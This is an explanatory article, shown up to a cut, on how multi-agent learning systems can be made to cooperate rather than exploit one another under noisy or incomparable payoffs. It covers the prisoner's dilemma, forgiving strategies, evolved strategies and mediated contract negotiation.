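# Training multi-agent systems to cooperate rather than exploit one another when payoffs are noisy or cannot be compared

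## Why agents trained on their own payoffs exploit one another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent chooses its moves using a policy, which gives a probability to each available move in every situation the agent can observe. After each move, the agent receives a number called its payoff (much of the literature calls it "reward"), and training adjusts the policy to increase these payoffs. An episode is one complete run, and an agent's return is its expected total payoff over an episode. Many authors give later payoffs less weight in that total.

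*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent settings by how the agents' payoffs relate. In cooperative settings, all agents share one payoff. In competitive settings, the payoffs sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, each agent has its own payoff and has reasons both to work with the others and to work against them. Mixed-motive settings often contain a social dilemma, which *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) describes as a tension between individual interest and the interests of others. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. Two fleets that fish the same lake face such a dilemma if each earns more by catching more but both earn less once the stock collapses.

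### The prisoner's dilemma

In the smallest social dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

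| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore Row's best reply (the move with the highest payoff, given the partner's move) in both cases. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

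Exploitation means gaining at the expense of a partner who cooperates. Row exploits Column in the lower left cell, where Row gets 2 more and Column gets 3 less than under mutual cooperation. When both defect, neither exploits the other, because neither cooperates. Two agents end up in that cell after each has tried to exploit the other.

A change is a weak improvement for all if it lowers no party's expected payoff. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation qualifies, since both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. Moving from mutual defection to Row exploiting Column does not, because Column's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

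An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can gain from a change without another losing. Of the four outcomes, all but mutual defection are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player exploits the other. When Row exploits Column, Row gets 5, its highest payoff, so any change that helps Column hurts Row. The effect of a rule that allows only changes that leave no player worse off therefore depends heavily on the status quo, the joint behaviour against which the rule compares a proposed change. If the status quo is mutual defection, the rule allows a move to mutual cooperation, but if one player is exploiting the other, it blocks every change that would help the exploited player.

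### What small selfish steps add up to

Most training methods change a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the agent's own return. Suppose Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y. Row's expected payoff in one round is

3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

With y fixed, Row's expected payoff falls at the rate 1 + y as x rises. This rate is positive whatever Column does, so every step of training makes Row less cooperative, and by symmetry the same goes for Column. Each step also changes the partner's payoff, but an agent trained only on its own payoff doesn't take that into account. If both agents almost always cooperate and each cuts its probability of cooperating by one percentage point, each gains about 0.02 from its own cut and loses about 0.03 from its partner's, so both end up about 0.01 worse off. Training continues in the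 same direction until both always defect and each gets 1.

Each agent's steps were right for a partner that stayed fixed, but the partner was changing too. This is naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own payoff and treats the others as part of a fixed environment. The analysis in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) starts from the premise that, at any single moment, a learner faces a stationary environment made up of the game and the other player's current strategy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this description is correct for frozen partners but incorrect for a training run in which every agent is changing at once.

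### What repetition makes possible

In a repeated game, the same agents play a base game many times and can make their moves depend on earlier rounds. A policy can then be conditional, cooperating with agents that cooperate and defecting against those that defect. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Whether cooperating with such a partner gives the higher payoff depends on the probability p that the game continues after each round. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation has an expected total payoff of 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, or 3/(1 − p). Steady defection yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p), which is no better than cooperation if p is at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − p²), which cooperation matches only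 once p reaches 2/3. When p is at least 2/3 (an expected length of three rounds or more), no reply to tit-for-tat beats steady cooperation, so two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium.

It matters that the players don't know when the game will end. If both know which round is last, both defect in it, because neither can be punished later. Cooperating in the round before then can't protect any future cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the end is uncertain, repetition doesn't rule out mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, along with many others that cover every intermediate frequency of cooperation.

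Even when cooperation becomes available, learners may miss it. An agent can discover that cooperation benefits it only if its partner already rewards cooperation. Against a partner whose moves do not depend on the past, defection is the best reply in every round, and once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), pairs of learners that make selfish gradient updates converge to mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and language models under naive multi-agent training collapse in a similar way. This tendency does not hold for all learners. A phase diagram in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) shows that two Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each move's value, can end in high cooperation, low cooperation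 or full defection depending on their learning parameters.

### Noise in actions, payoffs and measurements

So far we have assumed that agents always make the moves they intend and that every payoff is exact. Three things can go wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

An action error occurs when an agent makes a different move from the one it intended. An exercise by the Cultural Evolution Society gives the everyday example of someone who means to drive a friend to the airport but marks the wrong date and oversleeps. In the matrix, two agents who both intend to cooperate but slip independently in one move out of twenty have an expected payoff of about 2.95 each in a single round, so the direct loss is small. A conditional policy's response to the slip may reduce payoffs far more, because the partner sees a defection and cannot see the intention behind it.

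Payoff noise is random variation in the payoff an agent receives for the same joint behaviour. Suppose mutual cooperation gives Row a payoff of either 1 or 5 with equal chance. The average is still 3, and neither player has made a mistake. But if Row observes only its own payoff, it cannot tell a 1 from the result of mutual defection, or a 5 from the result of successful exploitation.

Measurement noise is the error in an estimated average payoff that comes from observing a limited number of episodes. Suppose a change truly adds 0.1 to the average payoff of the agent that receives 1 or 5, with one round per episode. If a tester observes 100 episodes before the change and 100 after it, the measured difference between the two averages will vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The beneficial change will look harmful in more than a third of such tests. Observing four times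 as many episodes halves the standard deviation, but it doesn't reduce payoff noise, which is a property of the environment, or prevent action errors.

### Whether payoffs share a scale

Training every agent in a social dilemma to raise the total of all payoffs makes sense only if the payoffs contain enough information for their total to be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives exact definitions of how much information such numbers contain, each specifying which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

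In the least informative case, an agent's outcomes can only be ranked. Each agent's payoffs can then be replaced separately by any numbers in the same order, so Row's 5, 3, 1 and 0 could become 100, 3, 2 and −7. The game is still a dilemma, because the inequalities that define it never compare Row's payoffs with Column's. But the change can reverse a comparison of averages. With the original numbers, a certain 3 beats an even chance of 5 or 0, which averages 2.5. With the new numbers, the same gamble averages 46.5 and beats the certain 3. Rankings are therefore enough when outcomes are certain. When payoffs are noisy, even the test for a weak improvement for all requires more than rankings, because it uses expected payoffs.

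With more information, we can compare the sizes of an agent's own gains, but the unit is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Formally, we can replace agent i's payoff uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is any positive number, bᵢ is any number, and both may differ between agents. This preserves the order of an agent's expected payoffs and the ratios between its gains, so Row's step from 1 to 3 is still twice its step from 0 to 1. But we can't say that Row gained more than Column lost, because their units may differ. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (2026) proves that multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive constant leaves its ranking of joint policies, its best replies and the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

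The unit in which payoffs are measured can affect learning more than it affects the equilibria. In plain gradient ascent, multiplying an agent's payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by ten, and learning rates can decide where training ends. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a population of learners with uniform rates goes to unconditional defection, while one with varied rates settles on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. An arbitrary choice of unit might therefore change where training ends, unless the training method normalises payoffs first.

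Payoffs are comparable when it is meaningful to say that one agent's gain is larger than another's loss. Formally, the multiplier a must now be the same for all agents, though the constants bᵢ may still differ. Payoffs can be meaningfully added across agents only under this condition. In the matrix, when play moves from mutual cooperation to Row's exploitation of Column, Row gains 2 and Column loses 3, so the total falls from 6 to 5. If Row's payoffs are expressed in a unit half as large, its numbers double. Row then gains 4 and Column still loses 3, so the total rises from 9 to 10. The change of unit reverses which outcome has the higher total without changing how either agent behaves or fares.

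The sum is the simplest welfare function, a formula that turns all agents' payoffs into one score for ranking outcomes. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) lists several others, most of which also need some comparison between individuals. The test for a weak improvement for all does not, because it compares each agent only with itself. It is also scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive constant never changes the result. But it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, and a theorem by Kenneth Arrow, which Amartya Sen extended to payoffs that have sizes but no common unit, limits how those gaps can be filled. When there are three or more outcomes and no comparisons between agents, no method can rank the outcomes completely and consistently for all possible payoffs, follow unanimous preferences, and judge each pair of outcomes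 by the payoffs in that pair alone without making one agent a dictator.

### Where a designer can act

A designer who wants to prevent exploitation can change the reward, so that agents are trained on something other than the game's own payoffs. The simulated commons are the case where designers do this. The crudest version rewards every agent with the total of all agents' payoffs. This requires comparable payoffs, and as Du and colleagues observe, agents cannot tell from a shared reward whose action earned it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) adds the objection that agents with a group reward overfit to their co-players' outcomes. Whatever the new reward is, the original payoffs still determine who gained and who lost.

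Another option is to change the learning rule. In opponent shaping, an agent's learning accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns, an effect that the small selfish steps described above ignore. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example in which agents that explicitly modelled their opponent's updates arrived at tit-for-tat without anyone having programmed it. Advantage Alignment, a method for training language models in social dilemmas, also changes the learning rule.

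The choice of training partners matters because a policy adapts to them. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so it may never meet a partner who exploits it or one who would repay its cooperation. Du and colleagues want agents that can reciprocate with like-minded strangers and still resist exploitation, and they think this requires sufficiently diverse behaviour during training. Researchers have used the choice of partners to shape both strategies bred to win the repeated prisoner's dilemma and agents trained against a varied pool.

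Finally, a designer can leave rewards and learning alone and control which changes are kept. A unanimous acceptance rule keeps a proposed change only if every party's payoff is at least as high as before. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) uses a related idea to discard a joint policy when all agents agree that another would be better for all of them. A unanimous rule needs no common scale for payoffs, but it can accept very different changes. Starting from mutual defection, it accepts steady cooperation, which gives each player 3. It also accepts alternating between rounds where both cooperate and rounds where Row exploits Column, which averages 4 for Row and 1.5 for Column. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and switching from either to the other would leave one player worse off. Rules about which changes to keep are used in the case of two negotiators and a mediator, in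 accepting changes under measurement noise, and in the contracts and mediators that language-model agents vote on. Bargaining solutions pick one outcome from the many that unanimity would allow.

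## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes, and strategies bred to win it

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round as long as neither makes a mistake. Tit-for-tat also had the highest average score in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which entrants' programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Its reputation later suffered because of action errors. The strategy is quick to punish a defection and cannot forgive one made by accident, as Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*.

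### What one slip does to tit-for-tat

Suppose Row and Column both play tit-for-tat, and Row slips once, in round 2.

| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, Row copies Column's cooperation while Column copies Row's accidental defection. They swap moves in round 4 and keep alternating after that, so each player averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

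This loop lasts until the next slip. In each round, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting because each copies the other. Another slip then returns them to the loop.

In the long run the four outcomes are equally likely, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round. To see why, suppose each outcome has probability 1/4 in some round. Without a slip, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each repeat, and each one-sided outcome leads to the other, so the probabilities stay at 1/4. Slips don't change them either, because a slip is as likely to turn a cooperation into a defection as the reverse. Since slips can lead from any outcome to any other, no other set of probabilities stays fixed, and play approaches this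 one from any starting point.

The error rate affects only how long the players take to reach this result, not the result itself. If each move has a 1% chance of error, a stretch of cooperation, alternation or mutual defection lasts about 50 rounds on average. A match of 20 rounds then has a two-in-three chance of containing no errors, while a match of several thousand rounds produces nearly the full loss. At a 5% error rate, the errors alone reduce each player's payoff by only about 0.05 a round, as we saw earlier, but retaliation raises the loss to 0.75.

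### How much forgiveness a partner cannot exploit

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability q after its partner defects. A larger q ends cycles of retaliation sooner but also reduces the penalty for defecting, so we want the largest q at which the partner still cannot gain by defecting.

The four payoffs are conventionally labeled T for defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Generous tit-for-tat depends only on its partner's last move, so a partner maximizing its long-run average payoff needs to compare only always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two. Without mistakes, always cooperating yields R per round.

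Steady defection meets cooperation with probability q, so it yields qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than R as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

A partner that alternates gets T each time it defects, because it cooperated in the round before. Each time it cooperates, it gets R with probability q and S otherwise. Over two rounds that makes T + qR + (1 − q)S, which is no better than 2R as long as

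q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Both conditions must hold, so the largest safe value is q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, which is 1/3 for these payoffs. Alternation sets this limit, because a player that forgave 40% of defections would still deter steady defection but would lose to a partner that defected every other round.

The formula uses only the partner's payoffs, because the partner is the one to deter. They appear only as ratios of differences, so changing their unit or zero point doesn't change the result. Two players whose payoffs have no common unit can therefore both use the rule, provided each knows the relative sizes of the other's gains. If their payoffs differ in more than unit or zero point, they will forgive at different rates.

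With q = 1/3, a slip between two generous players leads to an average of three one-sided rounds, counting the slip itself. The pair gets 5 points instead of 6 in each of those rounds, so they lose 3 points in all. If each move goes wrong with a small probability e, each player averages about 3 − 3e points a round. Generosity is a disadvantage against a steady defector, who gets 2.33 a round while the generous player gets 0.67.

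Tit-for-two-tats forgives differently, retaliating only after two defections in a row. When two such players meet, an isolated slip lowers their combined score by just 1 point, since neither reacts to it. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, so it averages 4 points a round while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

A player with a longer memory can forgive accidents without forgiving a fixed fraction of all defections. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) proposes a version of tit-for-tat that counts how often the partner has defected right after the player cooperated. If the player has cooperated n times and errors occur with probability e, a partner who always means to return cooperation will defect about en times, with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)n). The strategy forgives every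 defection as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above en, and otherwise plays ordinary tit-for-tat. (It uses different thresholds early on, when few errors are expected.) At an error rate of 5%, it tolerates 9 defections in 100 rounds, where about 5 would be expected by accident, and 543 in 10,000 rounds, where about 500 would be expected. A partner can hide some deliberate defections among the accidents, but they make up a shrinking share of all rounds as the game goes on. The player needs to know the error rate, which it can estimate by comparing the moves it intended with the moves it made.

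### Win-stay, lose-shift

A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. Suppose two such players are cooperating and Row defects by mistake. Row gets 5 and keeps defecting, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both defect and get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Cooperation therefore returns two rounds after the mistake, and this recovery doesn't depend on chance. The pair gets totals of 5 and 2 in those two rounds instead of 6 and 6, so each mistake loses them 5 points, more than a pair of generous players would lose.

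Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a player who always defects. It cooperates and gets 0, defects and gets 1, then cooperates again because 1 counts as a loss. It averages 0.5 a round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3.

That 3 equals the defector's payoff from mutual cooperation, so with these payoffs the rule only just removes the gain from steady defection. Errors give the defector an advantage, because two win-stay, lose-shift players average about 3 − 5e each, while a steady defector who also makes errors with probability e averages about 3 − 1.5e against one of them.

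The table gives long-run averages per round for all three rules, calculated from the payoffs. The last two columns leave errors out.

| Strategy | With a copy of itself, 1% errors | With a copy of itself, 5% errors | Against a steady defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.78 | 0.5 | 3 |

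Random variation in payoffs doesn't affect tit-for-tat or its generous variant as long as the player can see its partner's moves, because both rules respond to those moves. A player that applies win-stay, lose-shift to the payoffs it receives is more vulnerable. If mutual cooperation pays 1 or 5 with equal chance, as in the earlier example, that player will switch to defection after about half of the rounds in which both cooperated.

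How well win-stay, lose-shift performs depends on its partners. Hutter reports that in 1995 Wu and Axelrod tested it against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% error rate. It performed poorly, while generous tit-for-tat and a "contrite" variant of tit-for-tat did well. Yet *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes pairs of Q-learners that arrive at win-stay, lose-shift and sustain cooperation with it. These learners only had to cooperate with each other, whereas a tournament entrant also meets strategies that exploit it.

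### Breeding strategies for average score

Researchers can breed a strategy instead of designing one: they generate many variants, keep those that do best by some criterion, and repeat. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues did this with the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies from the literature and from volunteer programmers. They used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and bred strategies to maximise their average payoff against more than 170 opponents.

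The researchers started from several kinds of adjustable program, including lookup tables that assign a move to each recent history, small neural networks, and finite state machines, which choose a move according to an internal state and then change state in response to the partner's move. By default, each generation had 40 candidates. The ten with the best results survived, and mutation and recombination produced the rest of the next generation. This continued for up to 500 generations. The researchers used a different search method, particle swarm optimisation, for lookup tables that contain probabilities instead of fixed moves.

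They then ran a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The strategies had no access to the length of the match or to labels identifying their opponents. Bred strategies took the first eleven places. The winner, which averaged 2.955 points a round, was a lookup table that sets each move based on the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two moves.

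In a second tournament, each move had a 5% chance of flipping. DBS, a strategy that Au and Nau designed by hand for this situation, won with an average score of 2.573. It infers rules that describe the opponent, such as "always cooperates after mutual cooperation", treats occasional violations as possible accidents, and searches several moves ahead for its best reply. Two strategies that Harper and colleagues had bred at the same error rate came next. The winner of the error-free tournament finished outside the top fifteen.

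Two kinds of program were bred both with and without errors, so comparing the versions shows what breeding with errors achieved.

| Program | Errors during breeding | Average score without errors (rank) | Average score with 5% errors (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite state machine, 16 states | none | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| Finite state machine, 16 states | 5% | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
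| Neural network, 5 hidden units | none | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Neural network, 5 hidden units | 5% | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |

Breeding with errors lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.05 points a round in the tournament without errors and raised them by 0.12 to 0.14 in the tournament with errors. Not every program benefited this much. A probabilistic lookup table bred with errors came only eleventh in the noisy tournament, behind several hand-designed strategies. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds of recent history are too little when errors occur, because the same pair of moves could be a probe, an apology or a retaliation.

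The leading bred strategies never defect first. They cooperate fully with other strong strategies and retaliate quickly against weak ones that defect, but they also exploit some of the weaker strategies that try to defect against them. For example, one bred strategy that remembers only the last round always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and still cooperates 52% of the time after its partner defects against it. But if it defected and its partner cooperated, it always defects again. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating may therefore be exploited for the rest of the match.

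The strategies with the highest average scores were not the ones that beat the most opponents. None of the top fifteen by score was among the top fifteen by matches won. The unconditional defector outscored its opponent in about 162 of 175 matches, while the top-scoring lookup table did so in about 48. Tit-for-tat never won a match, because it can at best tie. Constant defection beats a cautious opponent by a few points, but both players get little more than 1 point a round, far less than the 3 points each would get by cooperating.

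Candidates were scored only on their own average payoff, so it wouldn't matter if opponents' payoffs were in another unit. Harper and colleagues note that breeding for average payoff did not produce extortion strategies, which enforce a payoff advantage over the partner, but that breeding for the difference in payoffs might. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues trained a strategy with a one-round memory to maximize that difference. It cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. Such a strategy never cooperates again after a single defection by either player, so the criterion that requires comparable payoffs also produced the less forgiving player.

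Most of the opponents in the tournament were ones the researchers had bred the strategies against, so the results show how well the strategies fit that pool. For a broader test, Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments, drawing the entrants for each at random from 195 strategies and varying match length, error rate and the chance that a match ends after each round. Strategies bred by Harper and colleagues took ten of the top fifteen places in the standard tournaments but none in the noisy ones.

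That second result needs some care, because the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Above 50%, a strategy makes the opposite of its intended move more often than not, and the overall leaders ranked highly because of those tournaments. But bred strategies were also missing from the top fifteen when Glynatsi and Knight looked only at error rates below 50%. Many of the leaders there were unforgiving, including one that defects forever after a single defection and one that always defects. Most of these error rates are far above the 5% used in breeding, and at such rates a partner's last move reveals little about its intentions. Breeding with errors therefore seems to prepare a strategy for roughly the error rate it was bred with, but not necessarily for much higher ones.

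Tournaments also reward cooperation only if matches last long enough. When Glynatsi and Knight ended matches at random, defecting strategies dominated the top places unless the chance of ending after each round was below 10%.

### Breeding for taking over a population

Knight and colleagues instead bred strategies to succeed in a Moran process, a model of a population of fixed size. In each step, every player plays every other, the model picks one player to copy with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the population. They bred three finite state machines to maximize the probability of taking over a population that starts with half the players using the candidate strategy and half using an opponent's, averaged over 150 opponents.

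Two of the three evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. The first opens with two cooperations and a defection, and cooperates afterwards only if its partner has made the same moves. The second opens with a cooperation and a defection. It cooperates with copies of itself from the fourth round on, and defects against almost every other strategy. Nobody programmed these handshakes or started the search from strategies that contained one. The third has no handshake. It cooperates with any strategy that cooperates, and defects for good after a few defections.

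Knight and colleagues then compared 164 strategies in populations of up to 14 players. In a population of 14, a single newcomer that does no better or worse than the rest takes over about 7% of the time (1/14). The best invader, a finite state machine bred for average score, took over in 21% of cases on average. The two strategies with evolved handshakes ranked only 46th and 30th as invaders. But when they held 13 of the 14 places, they took over in 99.7% and 99.5% of cases, more than any other strategy except a hand-designed one that also uses a handshake.

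A small calculation explains this difference. Suppose 13 players use a handshake strategy and a fourteenth uses Grudger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects forever. Ignoring the first few rounds of each match, two handshake players each get 3 a round. When a handshake player meets Grudger, the handshake includes a defection, so Grudger starts defecting and fails the handshake. Both then defect and get 1 a round. Grudger meets only handshake players, so it averages 1. Each handshake player meets twelve of its own kind and Grudger, so it averages (12 × 3 + 1)/13, or about 2.85.

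If the 13 had cooperated with the newcomer, everyone would have got 3. Refusing lowered each of their payoffs by 0.15 and the newcomer's by 2. A criterion based on a strategy's own average payoff counts only the loss to the 13, which would grow to 2 in a pool entirely of strangers. A criterion based on taking over a population also counts the newcomer's loss as a benefit, because a player with a lower payoff is less likely to be copied. The handshake is a poor invader because one handshake player among 13 Grudgers averages 1, while each Grudger averages 2.85.

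Selection therefore favours cooperation with strangers when most partners are strangers and a strategy's own payoff decides whether it survives. Breeding for average score against a varied pool meets both conditions, but entrants can break the first condition by filling the pool with their own strategies. Glynatsi and Knight describe an anniversary tournament in 2004 in which a team from Southampton University entered 60 strategies. These could recognise each other and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places.

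The two criteria also require different information about payoffs. In a Moran process, a player's chance of being copied depends on its payoff relative to the others', so payoffs must be comparable and have a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every payoff would give the players with 2.85 and 1 almost the same chance of being copied, although nothing about the game would have changed.

Errors make handshakes less reliable. If each move has a 5% chance of going wrong, two copies of a strategy complete a three-move handshake without error only 74% of the time. This may help explain why the only strategy that Knight and colleagues bred with errors, at a rate of 1%, was the only one without a handshake. But that strategy also had fewer internal states and came from a smaller population, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors. They cite earlier work with a handshake that corrects errors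 and can resist invasion in noisy conditions, so errors do not rule out self-recognition.

Selection doesn't always favour strategies that shut out strangers. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010), Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami placed 1,024 players on a grid, where each played its eight neighbours. Each player inherited a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. At low rates of mutation and replacement, players evolved to continue mutual cooperation almost always and to cooperate 23% of the time after being exploited. At high rates, they evolved to defect. Frequent mutation and replacement both make a player less likely to face the kind of partner its ancestors adapted to. When strategies could remember two rounds instead of one, cooperation survived at higher mutation rates.

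Later work also studied strategies with a two-round memory. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a reciprocal one that Su and colleagues discovered through multi-agent reinforcement learning. It outperforms most known strategies in pairs and spreads through evolving populations. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated 100 players with a 2% error rate and found cooperation in 81% of moves. Strategies with a two-round memory made up 61% of the population, and cooperation persisted until the error rate reached about 15%. These results fit the earlier calculation that tit-for-two-tats loses little to isolated slips, although it would do worse in a population where many players had learned to defect every other round.

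Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played the donor game, in which one player decides how much of its resources to give to another, who receives twice that amount. Agents could see how their current partner had recently treated others. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents used the survivors' strategies to guide their own. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, though results varied between runs with the same model. All three models are now old, so their ranking is of historical interest. As in a Moran process, an agent's survival depended on having more than others in its group, which could be measured because all agents held the same kind of resource.

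### When heavy-tailed payoff noise raises cooperation

The errors discussed so far affect which moves agents make. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* points out that such noise need not be a mistake for a learning agent, which has to try moves that currently look inferior to find out whether they are better. Payoff noise instead distorts what the agent learns from its moves.

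The effect of payoff noise on cooperation depends on the noise's distribution. Lévy noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so it produces extreme values much more often. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports an experiment with Q-learners in which Lévy noise in the payoffs raised cooperation by giving cooperative moves an advantage in the learners' estimates. This advantage did not appear with Gaussian noise or without noise.

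The learning rule helps to explain how noise can have a lasting effect. Write Q(s, a) for a Q-learner's running estimate of the long-term value of action a in situation s. After each round the learner replaces this estimate with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate, γ is the weight given to the future, and the last term is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next situation s′. An unusually large payoff thus raises one estimate, which then feeds into the estimates for situations that lead there. Because the rule takes the maximum, an estimate that is too high spreads more easily than one that is too low. In the experiment, a situation was simply the learner's own previous move, and the noise accumulated in such a way that cooperating after a defection came to look much better than defecting again.

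This makes Lévy noise a doubtful tool for preventing exploitation. The learners did not observe their partner's moves as part of the situation, so they could not learn to cooperate only with those who cooperated in return. A learner that cooperates because its estimates are distorted can be exploited by one whose estimates are accurate.

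## Two negotiators and a mediator: keeping only changes that both accept

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies protect a player by punishing the partner after the harm has happened, whereas a unanimous acceptance rule lets each party veto a change in advance. As we saw earlier, this rule lets Row and Column move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If Row later proposes to defect while Column keeps cooperating, the rule blocks the change because Column's payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Neither player can therefore abandon mutual cooperation alone, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

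A proposal can end mutual defection only if it changes both players' moves at once. A player who starts cooperating alone does worse, so that player would reject the change. A procedure that proposes changing one player's move at a time therefore never leaves mutual defection, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

A veto also protects whatever a party already has. If Row is already exploiting Column, the rule blocks the move to mutual cooperation, because that would cut Row's payoff from 5 to 3. If the rule covers every change of move, it also stops Column from defecting in response, which would raise Column's payoff from 0 to 1 but cut Row's from 5 to 1. Column is then worse off than it would be without the rule. A designer could avoid this by letting each party go back to defecting without permission, or by comparing proposals with mutual defection instead of current play.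 Either way, the baseline becomes what the parties get without an agreement, which is also the starting point in bargaining theory.

### A contract with a hundred clauses

Someone can propose the good outcome directly when there are only two moves to settle, but when there are many, nobody knows the good outcome and the parties have to search for it. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated such a search with two agents and a contract of 100 clauses, each either present or absent. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ contracts, or about 10³⁰, far too many to check.

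Each agent has its own 100 × 100 table of influences, H, which the researchers filled with random numbers between −1 and +1. If Sᵢ is 1 when the contract contains clause i and 0 when it doesn't, the agent's payoff is

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ.

The entry Hᵢᵢ is the value of clause i by itself, and the other entries give what a pair of clauses adds or takes away when both are present. The two tables are independent, so an agent is as likely to dislike a clause the other likes as to like it.

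A mediator starts from a random contract, flips one clause, and asks both agents to vote on the result. If both accept, the next proposal builds on the new contract. If either rejects it, the mediator returns to the last contract that both accepted and flips another clause. The companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), reports 2,500 proposals per run.

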